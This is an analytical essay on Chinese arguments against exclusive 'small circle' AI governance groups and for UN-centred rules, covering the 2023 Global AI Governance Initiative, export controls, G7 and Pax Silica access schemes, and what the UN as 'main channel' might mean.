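# Chinese arguments against "small circle" AI governance and for UN-centred rules

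## What the position says and who holds it

Chinese officials argue that every country should help make international rules for artificial intelligence, and that the United Nations is the right place to make them. They object to groups of mostly Western states writing the rules, or sharing the technology, among themselves.

"AI governance" means the laws, standards, treaties and institutions through which governments and companies try to influence how people build and use AI. No single international body is in charge of it. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, has had a set of AI principles since 2019. Both groups choose their own members, and China belongs to neither. The UN, where all 193 member states have a seat in the General Assembly, has passed resolutions on AI and in 2025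 created a scientific panel and a dialogue among governments.

The Chinese position combines an objection to exclusive groups, based on who gets left out, with a proposal to work through the UN instead. The proposal needs its own justification, because a government could resent the G7's role and still prefer a new treaty body, a regional forum, or no global rules at all. Chinese officials usually present the two together, but the strength of each has changed independently over the years, so it helps to consider them separately.

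### "Small circles" before AI

The phrase "small circle" (*xiao quanzi*) was in diplomatic use before Chinese officials applied it to AI. Xi Jinping used it in a speech to the online Davos meeting in January 2021. He described multilateralism as settling international affairs through consultation, and contrasted it with a list of things to avoid that begins "To build small circles or start a new Cold War" and goes on to threats, decoupling, supply disruption and sanctions (full text in China Daily, 2021). This was Xi's first address since Joe Biden had entered the White House, according to Fortune's *China President Xi Jinping says world must abandon 'outdated Cold-War mentality'* (2021). Biden had campaigned on repairing American alliances, so Xi was probably referring to those alliances.

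Xi's list mixes diplomacy with trade. A "small circle" may be a club that takes decisions for everybody or one that cuts other countries off from goods and technology, and the AI texts keep this double meaning. The English translation also varies. The 2021 text has "small circles", while a later version of the same speech, published by China Daily (2023), has "exclusive circles". The AI documents use a related phrase, "exclusive groups".

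### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China's main statement on the subject is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023 at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It has a preamble and eleven proposals. Many of the proposals concern risk testing, privacy, bias and ethics, and a Western government could sign most of those without much trouble. Four concern who makes the rules and who gets the technology.

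The Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) calls for anyone supplying AI products abroad to respect the receiving country's sovereignty and obey its laws. The Chinese version, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is slightly stronger than the English, adding that suppliers should accept the jurisdiction of local law. Its ban on manipulating foreign public opinion is also sharper because it refers to using an *advantage* in AI technology for that purpose, which reflects a worry about the countries that lead in AI.

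The core of the complaint is the proposal on equality, which would give every country the same right to build and use AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system". The phrase "social system" rules out denying a country the technology because of its form of government. China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", technological monopolies, and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions the day before Xi spoke.

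That sentence is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it opposes only groups formed *to obstruct* other countries' development. It doesn't cover a group that writes a code of conduct for its own members and obstructs nobody. The wider objection, that a few states should not set the rules for everyone, must be drawn from other parts of the text, and officials spelled it out only later. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, did so at the Security Council in December 2024.

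The Initiative calls for "wide participation and consensus-based decision-making", a gradual approach, and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". At the UN, consensus normally means that a text passes without a vote because no state objects strongly enough to stop it. If that is the meaning here, any determined government could block a rule it disliked. But the Initiative also refers to "broad consensus", which sounds looser, and does not specify how many states would be enough. It also allows companies, research institutes and civil organisations to take part.

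The last proposal covers both developing countries and the UN. China wants more "representation and voice" for developing countries, "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries", and outside help to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. Equal rights to build AI are of little use to a state without data centres or engineers, which is why capacity-building (training, infrastructure and technical help) appears in nearly every later Chinese text. The proposal then addresses institutions: "We support discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution".

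The Initiative supports talks on an institution but does not specify its members, voting rules, budget, powers or relation to existing UN agencies. The description would fit a committee of scientists that publishes an annual report as well as an inspectorate with the right to enter data centres. The Initiative also does not use the phrase "main channel", now the standard Chinese formula for the UN's role.

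Opposition to exclusive groups and support for a UN institution were both prominent in China's position from the first day. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a short summary issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on 18 October, kept both points but dropped the passages on open-source technology and monopolies. China still treats the full 2023 text as the base of its position. In November 2025, it submitted the text again as its contribution to a UN commission on science and technology for development (China, 2025).

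### How the wording moved

China's support for the UN grew firmer in 2024. The Shanghai Declaration, issued that July at China's annual AI conference, backed the UN as "the primary platform for AI governance", in the words of China Daily. In September the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told a meeting that China and Zambia had organised at UN headquarters in New York that the world has "only one system and one set of rules", with the UN at the centre, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*. He said countries should therefore establish a mechanism for AI governance within the UN framework, open to all nations on equal terms. This went further than the Initiative, which had supported only discussion of an institution. Wang also extended the complaint about exclusion by objecting to states that make their own values the sole standard of judgement.

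Wang pointed to a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, which China proposed and the Assembly adopted in July 2024. By his count, 143 states signed on. Their support is good evidence that many governments want training and infrastructure, but weaker evidence that they share China's view of "small circle" governance or want the UN to write the rules, since the United States also supported the resolution.

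The next big document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which the Shanghai conference released on 26 July 2025, was milder in one respect. None of its thirteen points contains a sentence against exclusive groups, at least in the translation of Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Perhaps the organisers wanted a plan that foreign governments and companies could join without taking sides. The phrase "main channel" appears in point 11, but in a sentence about helping developing countries bridge the digital divide and building a system of global *digital* governance. For technical standards, the plan relies on one UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union, and two bodies outside the UN, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

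The plan also made the vague "international institution" of 2023 more specific. China now backed two UN projects, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue hosts discussion, but neither can make binding rules.

The firmest official wording came two months later, on 24 September 2025, when Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu urged the Security Council to support the UN as "the main channel for global AI governance". The summary of his remarks in *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not qualify this wording with a clause about the digital divide. He gave something closer to an argument the next day, at the launch of the Global Dialogue.

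In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) applied the Global Governance Initiative to AI. Xi had put forward this broader proposal on world order earlier that month at a summit in Tianjin. Its five principles are sovereign equality, international rule of law, multilateralism, people-centredness and action. From sovereign equality, the principle that states have equal legal standing whatever their size or power, Ma concluded that all states are equally entitled to take part in decisions, so AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". He cited the rule of law as a reason to resist "overstretching" national security and to keep AI from serving as an instrument of hegemony. He linked multilateralism to the UN's role as the main channel and to a plan to build a governance framework and standards "gradually". He took people-centredness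 to mean that all countries should share the benefits, and action to mean carrying out existing UN agreements. The implicit reasoning is that if every state has an equal claim to take part, the natural forum is one where every state already has a seat.

When Xi himself addressed the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, he did not call the UN the main channel. In the official English of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked countries to "practice true multilateralism and recognize the important role of the United Nations". The Chinese phrase *qieshi fahui* is stronger than "recognize" and means something like "bring into real play", but in both languages an important role is still less than the role of main channel. Xi did not mention exclusive groups either. He complained of countries that overstretch national security and place their own security above that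 of others, and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Chinese statements had by then variously described the excluding party as an ideological bloc, the wealthy nations and a single country.

This may not mean much. Xi was also welcoming a new intergovernmental AI organisation based in Shanghai, and the speech may have been an awkward place to insist on the UN's primacy, though no official has given that as the reason. The stronger wording returned within five weeks, when Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at the foreign ministry, said China "has always supported the U.N. as the main channel" for governing AI (Sun, 2026, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*). "Always" is an overstatement, since the phrase is absent from the 2023 Initiative. A ministry spokesperson repeated the phrase on 28 September, when a reporter asked whether a new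 China-US dialogue on AI marked a change of position (Global Times, 2026, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*).

Two outside scholars, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), find a "deliberate use of normative ambiguity" in China's AI statements at the UN in 2024 and 2025 in their paper *Framing AI at the UN*. The statements are certainly ambiguous, and China keeps several options open by referring variously to the UN as a main channel and to its central or important role. It is harder to tell from the wording alone whether the ambiguity is deliberate, because different speakers, occasions and translators would produce some of the same variation.

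### Fu Ying and Xue Lan

Outside the government, two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing often represent Chinese thinking on AI governance to foreign audiences, though both have ties to the state.

Fu Ying served as vice foreign minister and as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, then chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She is the founding chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). She no longer speaks for the foreign ministry, but she writes within its framework and endorses Xi's initiatives by name.

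Fu Ying emphasises the role of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. At a forum in Beijing in November 2019, on a panel with Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, she argued that the two countries carry a greater responsibility than others to think about what should be done, and that they first had to decide whether to coordinate with each other or confront each other. Her notes for the forum appeared later as Fu (2020), *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*.

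Fu returned to the theme around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), she separates three levels of concern about AI safety: harm from present applications, risks from future systems, and geopolitical interference that stops countries from working on either. She blames the interference on American efforts to block China's technological progress, and writes that "some major countries are attempting to shut down collaborative platforms". This is the closest she comes to the official complaint about exclusion, but her concern is the loss of scientific cooperation, especially between China and the United States, and she says little about which states write the rules. The article mentions the UN as the place where China's capacity-building resolution passed.

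Fu's later essay for the journal *Horizons*, *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, follows the same pattern. She praises the Global Governance Initiative and lists its five principles, but she doesn't argue for the UN as the forum for AI rules or use the phrase "small circle". The cooperation she describes in most detail is a project on AI-enabled weapons that CISS began in 2019 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. These writings therefore don't justify citing her as an advocate of UN-centred rules. She isn't dissenting from official policy either, since Wang Yi said in October 2026 that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

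Xue Lan is a public policy scholar who has never been a diplomat. He is dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international graduate college, and heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance. He also chairs the expert committee on AI governance that China's science ministry set up in 2019. "Agile governance", one of the eight principles the committee issued, also appears in the 2023 Initiative. Xiao Qian, who hosts CISS's *Global South, Middle Powers, and the Emerging Order of AI Governance* (2026), is both deputy director at Fu's centre and vice dean at Xue's institute.

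Fu and Xue differ mostly in where they start. Fu asks whether two rival powers can cooperate at all, and treats institutions as something that might follow. Xue starts from the institutions and is mainly concerned with how the many overlapping bodies already working on AI could fit together.

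## The case against exclusive groups

The two senses of "small circle" lead to separate complaints, one about rules and one about technology, and a country can have one complaint without the other. Kenya could buy all the chips it wanted and still have no say in a code of conduct that the G7 wrote. China signed an international declaration on AI safety in November 2023, when American law already stopped Nvidia from selling China the best chips.

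Ambassador Fu Cong objected to a few countries controlling both AI technology and its rules at the Security Council on 19 December 2024, with the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, in the chair. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he said that AI is "not a cake to be divided among a small group of people" and that a handful of countries should not determine how the world governs it. He also opposed countries that impose their own rules on others, and "small cliques that target certain countries" ("small circles" in China Daily's report, *China's envoy* (Zhang, 2024)). He then criticised ideological barriers that stop countries, especially developing ones, from using new technology on an equal footing.

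His remedy for all of this was to make the UN the main channel. That addresses the complaint about rules fairly well, but it addresses the complaint about technology much less, because a seat in the General Assembly doesn't entitle a country to buy chips.

### Who writes the rules

In steps, the complaint about rules runs like this:

1. AI affects every country.
2. Countries that a technology affects should have a say in the rules for it.
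3. Clubs deny most countries that say.
4. Therefore the rules that clubs write lack legitimacy.

"Legitimacy" here means a claim on other people's respect that doesn't depend on the power of whoever made the rule.

Few critics dispute that AI affects every country. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by experts on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, notes that the minerals and training data used for AI come from all over the world and that companies deploy general-purpose systems across borders.

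It is less clear that being affected by AI entitles a country to a say in its rules. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, many African governments pay more to borrow, yet nobody proposes giving them votes on its board. "A say" could also mean anything from commenting on a draft to vetoing it. Philosophers usually apply the principle to people, whereas Chinese officials apply it to states, on the basis of sovereign equality. This gives a government that never asks its own citizens about AI the same claim to a seat as one that does. Defenders of the UN can answer that nobody has found another workable way to represent eight billion people, which may be true but is an argument from convenience.

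The evidence is best for the claim about clubs. The advisory body took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of them each of the 193 member states had joined. The seven were:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
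- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

Only the G7 states (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all of them. Another 21 states had joined only one, and 118 had joined none. Participation differed sharply by region. All 29 states in the UN's Western European and Others group had joined at least one, as had 22 of the 23 in the Eastern European group. But 48 of the 54 African states had joined none, along with 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

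The count of 118 leaves out regional efforts and UN texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, so these states aren't absent from AI governance altogether. But a state counts as taking part if it endorsed a text, even if it didn't help write it, so probably fewer states have real influence than the figures suggest. China is not one of the 118, since it belongs to the G20 and signed at Bletchley. Its diplomats are therefore speaking largely for other countries when they complain about who writes the rules. Their complaints about access to technology are on China's own behalf.

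Some groups let other countries sign up to their texts later. The advisory body acknowledges that the OECD, G7 and Council of Europe texts allow this, but doubts that enough countries will join quickly enough. Countries that join later also have to accept wording that others chose.

Even so, the conclusion is broader than the premises allow. Outsiders have little to complain of beyond side effects if seven governments write rules only for companies in their own countries, but they do have a grievance if the seven write rules for everybody. At the same Security Council meeting, Blinken described the G7 text as "a code of conduct for AI developers all across the world". It recommends safety tests, research into harms and public reporting of a system's limitations. The code is voluntary, but a company that wants customers in G7 countries has a reason to follow it wherever it is based.

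The argument therefore supports the narrower claim that a club may govern its own members but has no standing to govern outsiders. The advisory body similarly calls selectivity "understandable at an early stage" and says that global representation matters more as governance matures. It wants new UN bodies to work with the clubs rather than replace them.

The case against exclusive groups also includes a practical argument that doesn't depend on fairness. If only some states ban a dangerous use of AI, developers can continue in a country that didn't take part, so every country has to accept the ban and there has to be a way to check compliance. This argument is better than the one about legitimacy because it gives a group's members a self-interested reason to let others in.

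### Who gets the technology

The 2023 Initiative asserts an equal right to develop and use AI. The complaint about technology is that controls on chip exports and limits on who may use the best American models keep some states from exercising that right. Washington justifies the restrictions on security grounds, but Chinese officials reply that it has stretched "security" to cover ordinary commerce.

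Fu Cong (2024) gave the fullest version of this argument in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, two months before his "cake" speech. He accused "individual countries" of using security as an excuse to strangle foreign high-tech firms, and of organising small groupings to exclude specific countries. American officials had described their policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Fu said the yard had become large and the fence an Iron Curtain. In his view, the real purpose was to protect a monopoly and hold back other countries' development.

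Critics reply that security can justify denying technology to other countries. Governments refuse to sell one another missile parts, and few people think this violates any country's right to develop. Blinken told the Council that AI can make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, and that repressive governments already use AI surveillance against journalists and dissidents. China accepts the principle that security can justify denial. In October Fu asked for developing countries to have peaceful technology without discrimination "while advancing non-proliferation goals", and in December he wanted to reduce the risk of proliferation in military AI.

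The dispute is therefore over which controls are acceptable. Fu did not say in either speech which ones China would accept, so the term "overstretching" expresses little more than an objection. Choosing them is hard in any case, because the same chip can train a medical model or a system for picking military targets, and the seller can't tell from the chip which it will be used for.

The critics also reply that a right to develop AI does not include a right to another country's technology. A state can be free to train engineers, build data centres and design chips even if no one is obliged to supply it with processors. On this reading, the American controls leave China's right intact, and Chinese firms are exercising it. Alibaba, for instance, has unveiled its own new AI chip, according to Quartz.

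This works better against some controls than others. Since October 2022, the American rules have also covered certain chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington is stopping willing sellers in other countries as well as declining to sell. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, also makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), and if a buyer can't go elsewhere, a refusal to sell has nearly the same effect as a ban.

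### Which groups fit the description

The OECD admits new members only when the existing ones agree, though other states may adhere to its AI principles. The Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020 and partnered with the OECD in 2024, has a broader membership that includes Brazil, India and Senegal. Outsiders have no part in the drafting, but exclusion does not cut off their access to chips or models. The same is true of the Hiroshima process, the 2023 talks chaired by Japan that produced the G7 code. The G7 has no procedure for applying to join, so other governments can only support what its members have agreed.

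The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park is a more awkward case for China. The British government chose the guests, and most countries had no part in it, so by headcount it was a small circle. China was one of the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, signed the declaration, two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative. Its signature suggests that Chinese officials will tolerate small groups that include China. A more charitable reading is that China, like most governments, will join an imperfect forum while arguing for a better one.

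The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in November 2024, falls between the two complaints. It links government bodies that test advanced AI systems. Its founding members included Kenya and Singapore but not China. Blinken said its researchers were creating shared benchmarks for testing and evaluating AI. Countries outside the network lose no equipment and no vote on any law, but they miss the exchange of methods. If developers everywhere adopt the benchmarks, these countries will have to accept tests they did not help design.

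Pax Silica is mainly about technology. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it began in December 2025, when several governments signed a declaration on supply chains for semiconductors, data infrastructure and AI hardware at a summit convened by the US State Department. It is open to countries that Washington accepts as partners. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) lists Japan, the UK, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India among the signatories. India and the Philippines are not rich Western states, so membership depends more on relations with Washington than on wealth.

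Outsiders lose a place in the preferred supply chain. The harm to China is hard to estimate, because American export law would apply to China with or without Pax Silica. But Fu's phrase about "small enclaves with high walls" fits this group better than the OECD.

The G7's discussions in June 2026 went further, because they concerned access to the models themselves. On 12 June the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic, an American AI company, to block foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not block only foreign nationals on a shared cloud service, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. Observers believed the directive was the first export control on specific AI models.

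At their meeting in Évian, France, a few days later, G7 leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", according to three diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The partners might be countries or companies, and Washington would in effect decide who qualified. Everyone else would lose access to the models and whatever protection they offer. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes French concern that governments need such tools to defend energy, water and health networks.

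The leaders were still discussing the scheme when the summit closed, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The US government lifted the controls at the end of the month, but the Commerce Department can still withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

For a few weeks, America's closest allies were outside the circle too. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a research institute, said in an interview for *'Making China the elephant in the room'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Anthropic did not think the security concern warranted the order, according to Newsday (2026). The charge that Washington overstretches security is easier to take seriously when an American company and allied governments make a similar one. Zhao Haibing, vice chair of China's top economic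 agency, took the opportunity on the last day of the summit to criticise "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches", Quartz reports.

The newest case is Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). China belongs to the G20, as do India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. States without their own seat would miss the negotiation but would not lose access to any technology. Officials who object to any rule-making short of the full UN should object to the compact, but those who object only to groups that exclude China have no reason to.

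### The case for clubs

At a closed lunch in Évian on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead, but nothing binding came of the lunch. Amodei's proposals included structured access to frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and trade in chips and components that excluded China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Both men run companies that would have a large stake in such a coalition, so they are hardly neutral, but some reasons for a small group don't depend on their word.

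One argument for small groups is that very few states can build frontier AI. The United States and China control 90% of global computing power, a figure Osmonbekov takes from the 2026 AI Index. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* gives the same share for the computing power that frontier AI requires. If only a few countries can build the most dangerous systems, an agreement among them would cover most of the danger, and waiting for 193 governments would add delay but little safety. The UN advisory body's report partly supports this argument, noting that the cost of any given AI system falls over time while the cost of the most advanced systems rises. A small group might therefore be enough to control the newest systems, but not the same capabilities a few years later, when many more countries can afford them.

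Small groups can also move faster. The G7 began the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published its code that October. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but the General Assembly didn't approve them until the following August. This comparison overstates the G7's advantage a little, because its members didn't have to give anything up to agree on a voluntary code. When they discussed access to American models, which the other six members wanted, they didn't reach a deal.

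Another argument rests on shared values. Blinken pointed to the first international treaty on AI. The European Union, the United States and nine other countries signed it in 2024, committing themselves to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who addressed the same meeting, wanted a multilateral research institute to set norms "rooted in democratic values". A forum of all governments would struggle to agree on strict limits on political surveillance, because some of its members practise it. Like-minded governments may also find it easier to enforce what they agree. Brookings (2026) urged the G7 to accept the AI companies' offer of standards and make those standards enforceable.

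This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Stanford HAI records that at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that 60 countries had endorsed. Axios reports that under Donald Trump, shared values are no longer enough to support America's alliances.

The argument from capability is stronger, but it doesn't support the clubs its advocates usually have in mind. China is one of the two countries with the capability, so a group that chose its members on that basis would admit China long before Canada. Stanford HAI counts 1,618 AI models from the United States up to 2025 and 849 from China, against 229 from Britain, 141 from France and 125 from Canada.

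A defender of a Western group could answer that the United States has enough computing power on its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which argues for a computing coalition of the free world, puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. Whether that is enough depends on the group's aim. Excluding China makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of it, but a group meant to stop anyone from releasing a system that helps terrorists make a pathogen would be missing the second-largest developer. Amodei pursued both aims at Évian, where he proposed a chip trade without China and cooperation against bioterrorism. The US government seems to recognise that the second aim requires China's involvement. Ng and Chan report that after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to hold their own dialogue on AI.

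## Why the UN, and what "main channel" means

Chinese officials repeatedly call for the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, but they do not say what powers it would have or what would happen to the work the OECD and the G7 already do. A government could therefore accept all their criticisms of "small circles" and still not know what it would be agreeing to by endorsing the phrase.

"Main channel" could mean that the UN is the sole rule-maker, and other bodies' rules have no international standing. It could mean that the UN connects other bodies and helps them settle conflicts between their rules while they continue their own work. Or it could mean that the UN gives rules legitimacy by letting every state approve or reject them there, while others draft and enforce them.

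Suppose the G7 designed a safety test for new AI models. If the UN were the sole rule-maker, the test would have no standing abroad until the UN adopted its own test. If the UN were a hub, it would compare the test with those used in China and elsewhere, and try to get each country to accept the others' results. If the UN's job were to confer legitimacy, the G7 would ask the General Assembly to approve its test.

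### What Chinese scholars mean by it

In July 2023, three months before Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, Zeng Yi proposed a new UN agency as a hub to connect existing AI governance efforts. Zeng was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and later sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. In *Weaving a global network of AI governance*, Zeng (2023) described the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI as regional efforts that were not open enough to coordinate the whole world. Each organisation in his network would keep its own focus. He also expected more groups to appear, for example under the G20 and BRICS, so he did not want the UN to have a monopoly.

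Zeng called this arrangement a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. The UN would coordinate the organisations, and they would also coordinate with one another. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, countries would treat the rules as experiments and revise them periodically.

He was vaguer about the agency itself. He followed the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, in suggesting three models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research. An agency with the powers of all three would be much more than a hub, while one that only reviewed research would be much like the scientific panel the UN has since created.

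By January 2026 Zeng wanted something stronger. He told the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the world needs an efficient international body with *zhixingli*, the power to carry things out, and that the UN's recent efforts should go further. He was talking about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every respect, and the higher stakes may explain the change. He still said the body's job was to coordinate, and he didn't say it had to be part of the UN.

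Xue Lan also wants China to support the UN firmly as the main channel and to "actively encourage and participate in various other bilateral and multilateral dialogue mechanisms". At a UN consultation in March 2026, he recommended making national and regional approaches interoperable, so that they work together without becoming identical, according to a notice from his own institute (I-AIIG, *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance*, 2026).

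The clearest definition of "main channel" comes from Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji, two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. In a footnote to *The United Nations as the “Main Channel” for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Jiang and Jiang (2026) explain that the UN's role is to tie the various mechanisms together, align their norms and provide public guarantees, with the active cooperation of everyone else. The phrase does not mean an exclusive right to lead. This gives the UN less authority than a regulator but a broader job than a technical coordinator. They also credit the UN with political legitimacy, though mainly as a reason it would make a good hub.

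Chinese sources sometimes refer to more than one main channel. China Daily's *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024), which the World Internet Conference in Beijing produced, calls multilateral processes in general the "primary channels" and gives the UN a leading role among them.

None of these scholars wants the UN to be the only rule-maker. Among officials, Wang Yi came closest to that position in 2024 with his phrase "one set of rules". Critics who attack the idea of a world AI regulator are therefore disputing one possible meaning of the official slogan, and their objections hardly apply to the scholars who have tried to interpret it.

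### The argument from fragmentation

Xue wants a hub mainly because too many bodies are making rules without one. He made this argument in a People's Daily conversation with Tang Shiqi of Peking University and Song Guoyou of Fudan, which the newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated in *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. The conversation was probably published between mid-March and the end of June 2026, because the newsletter also translated an article from the same day about a law that had passed in March and would take effect on 1 July.

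Xue says that the UN, the OECD and others are writing guidelines, and that countries have their own standards. Nobody coordinates them, so they overlap and sometimes conflict. Countries then face a "maze of rules" that is expensive to follow and achieves much less than it should. Xue also thinks that fragmentation weakens the "universal binding force" of rules.

The point about costs is plausible. Zhou Yajin, an expert interviewed by the People's Daily (2026) for another article, said that a model from one country can serve users worldwide, so its developer's costs would rise steeply if regional laws diverged too far. But Zhou was talking about legislation, and the UN could persuade the OECD and UNESCO to fully align their principles without changing the EU's AI Act.

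Overlap between international bodies may also do less harm than Xue suggests. The G20 drew on the OECD's principles for its own, so a country that follows one set already largely follows the other. Xue gives no example of two international texts that a country cannot follow at the same time.

He gives a different reason why rules bind less. He blames "unilateralism and protectionism", and says the leading AI countries now compete rather than cooperate. He may well be right, but this weakens the case for a coordinator. A hub can help governments that want compatible rules but haven't managed to write them, though it can do much less for those whose rules differ because they are competing with each other.

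Even if coordination is needed, it doesn't follow that the UN should do it, particularly as Xue's own list of uncoordinated bodies begins with the UN. Huw Roberts and three co-authors share much of his diagnosis in *Global AI Governance* (2024). They think rivalry between states and the poor condition of international institutions make an ambitious new body unrealistic, and they would rather strengthen the existing regime complex by improving coordination between its members and giving them more capacity.

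This is closer to Zeng's network than it sounds, because he too wanted the organisations to coordinate among themselves. The disagreement is over whether one organisation has to be at the centre and, if so, which one. The OECD is a serious candidate. Jiang and Jiang cite Roberts and his co-authors for the view that it has the expertise, the power to bring people together and the influence over norms that a central body needs. The OECD runs a public database of AI policies and hosts the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI, and the G7's Hiroshima process built on its work.

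The OECD's weakness as a coordinator is that it needs the acceptance of the countries it coordinates, and China and most developing countries have no vote in it. The argument from fragmentation therefore also relies on the complaint about who writes the rules, since efficiency might favour the OECD but only the UN already gives every state a seat. However, the UN has a similar problem, because the United States does not accept it as a coordinator.

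### What the UN has done

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, about safe and trustworthy systems for sustainable development. The United States proposed it and more than 120 states sponsored it. China's resolution on capacity-building followed in July, with 143 sponsors by Wang Yi's count. Both passed without a vote. The UN has 193 members, so by these figures at least 70 states sponsored both resolutions. This is another reason not to read sponsorship as support for either country's view.

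The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue began as promises in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, a broad statement on digital technology. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, and the Assembly approved both bodies by consensus in August 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries wanted states to help shape the panel. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

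The consensus didn't last. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by a recorded vote of 117 to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. States miss votes for many reasons, but Song concedes that some countries with little AI of their own are not very keen to help build a global system because they have yet to feel the technology's effects.

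The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, where Xue's institute co-hosted an official side event on scientific collaboration, according to I-AIIG. Guterres said at the Dialogue's launch that every country would have "a seat at the table of AI", and the agenda for its annual meetings includes safety, gaps in capacity and the interoperability of national rules. In August, about six weeks after the Geneva session, Xue and Chen (2026) still complained in *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* that mechanisms overlap and that international coordination keeps getting harder. Xue had described the same problem as a maze in the spring, and one meeting could hardly have changed it.

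None of these resolutions requires a state to do anything about AI at home. The Compact is a political commitment, and neither of the new bodies can make binding rules. The UN can produce binding law, such as the convention against cybercrime that Jiang and Jiang cite, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024. But that convention covers crime rather than AI in general, and a treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

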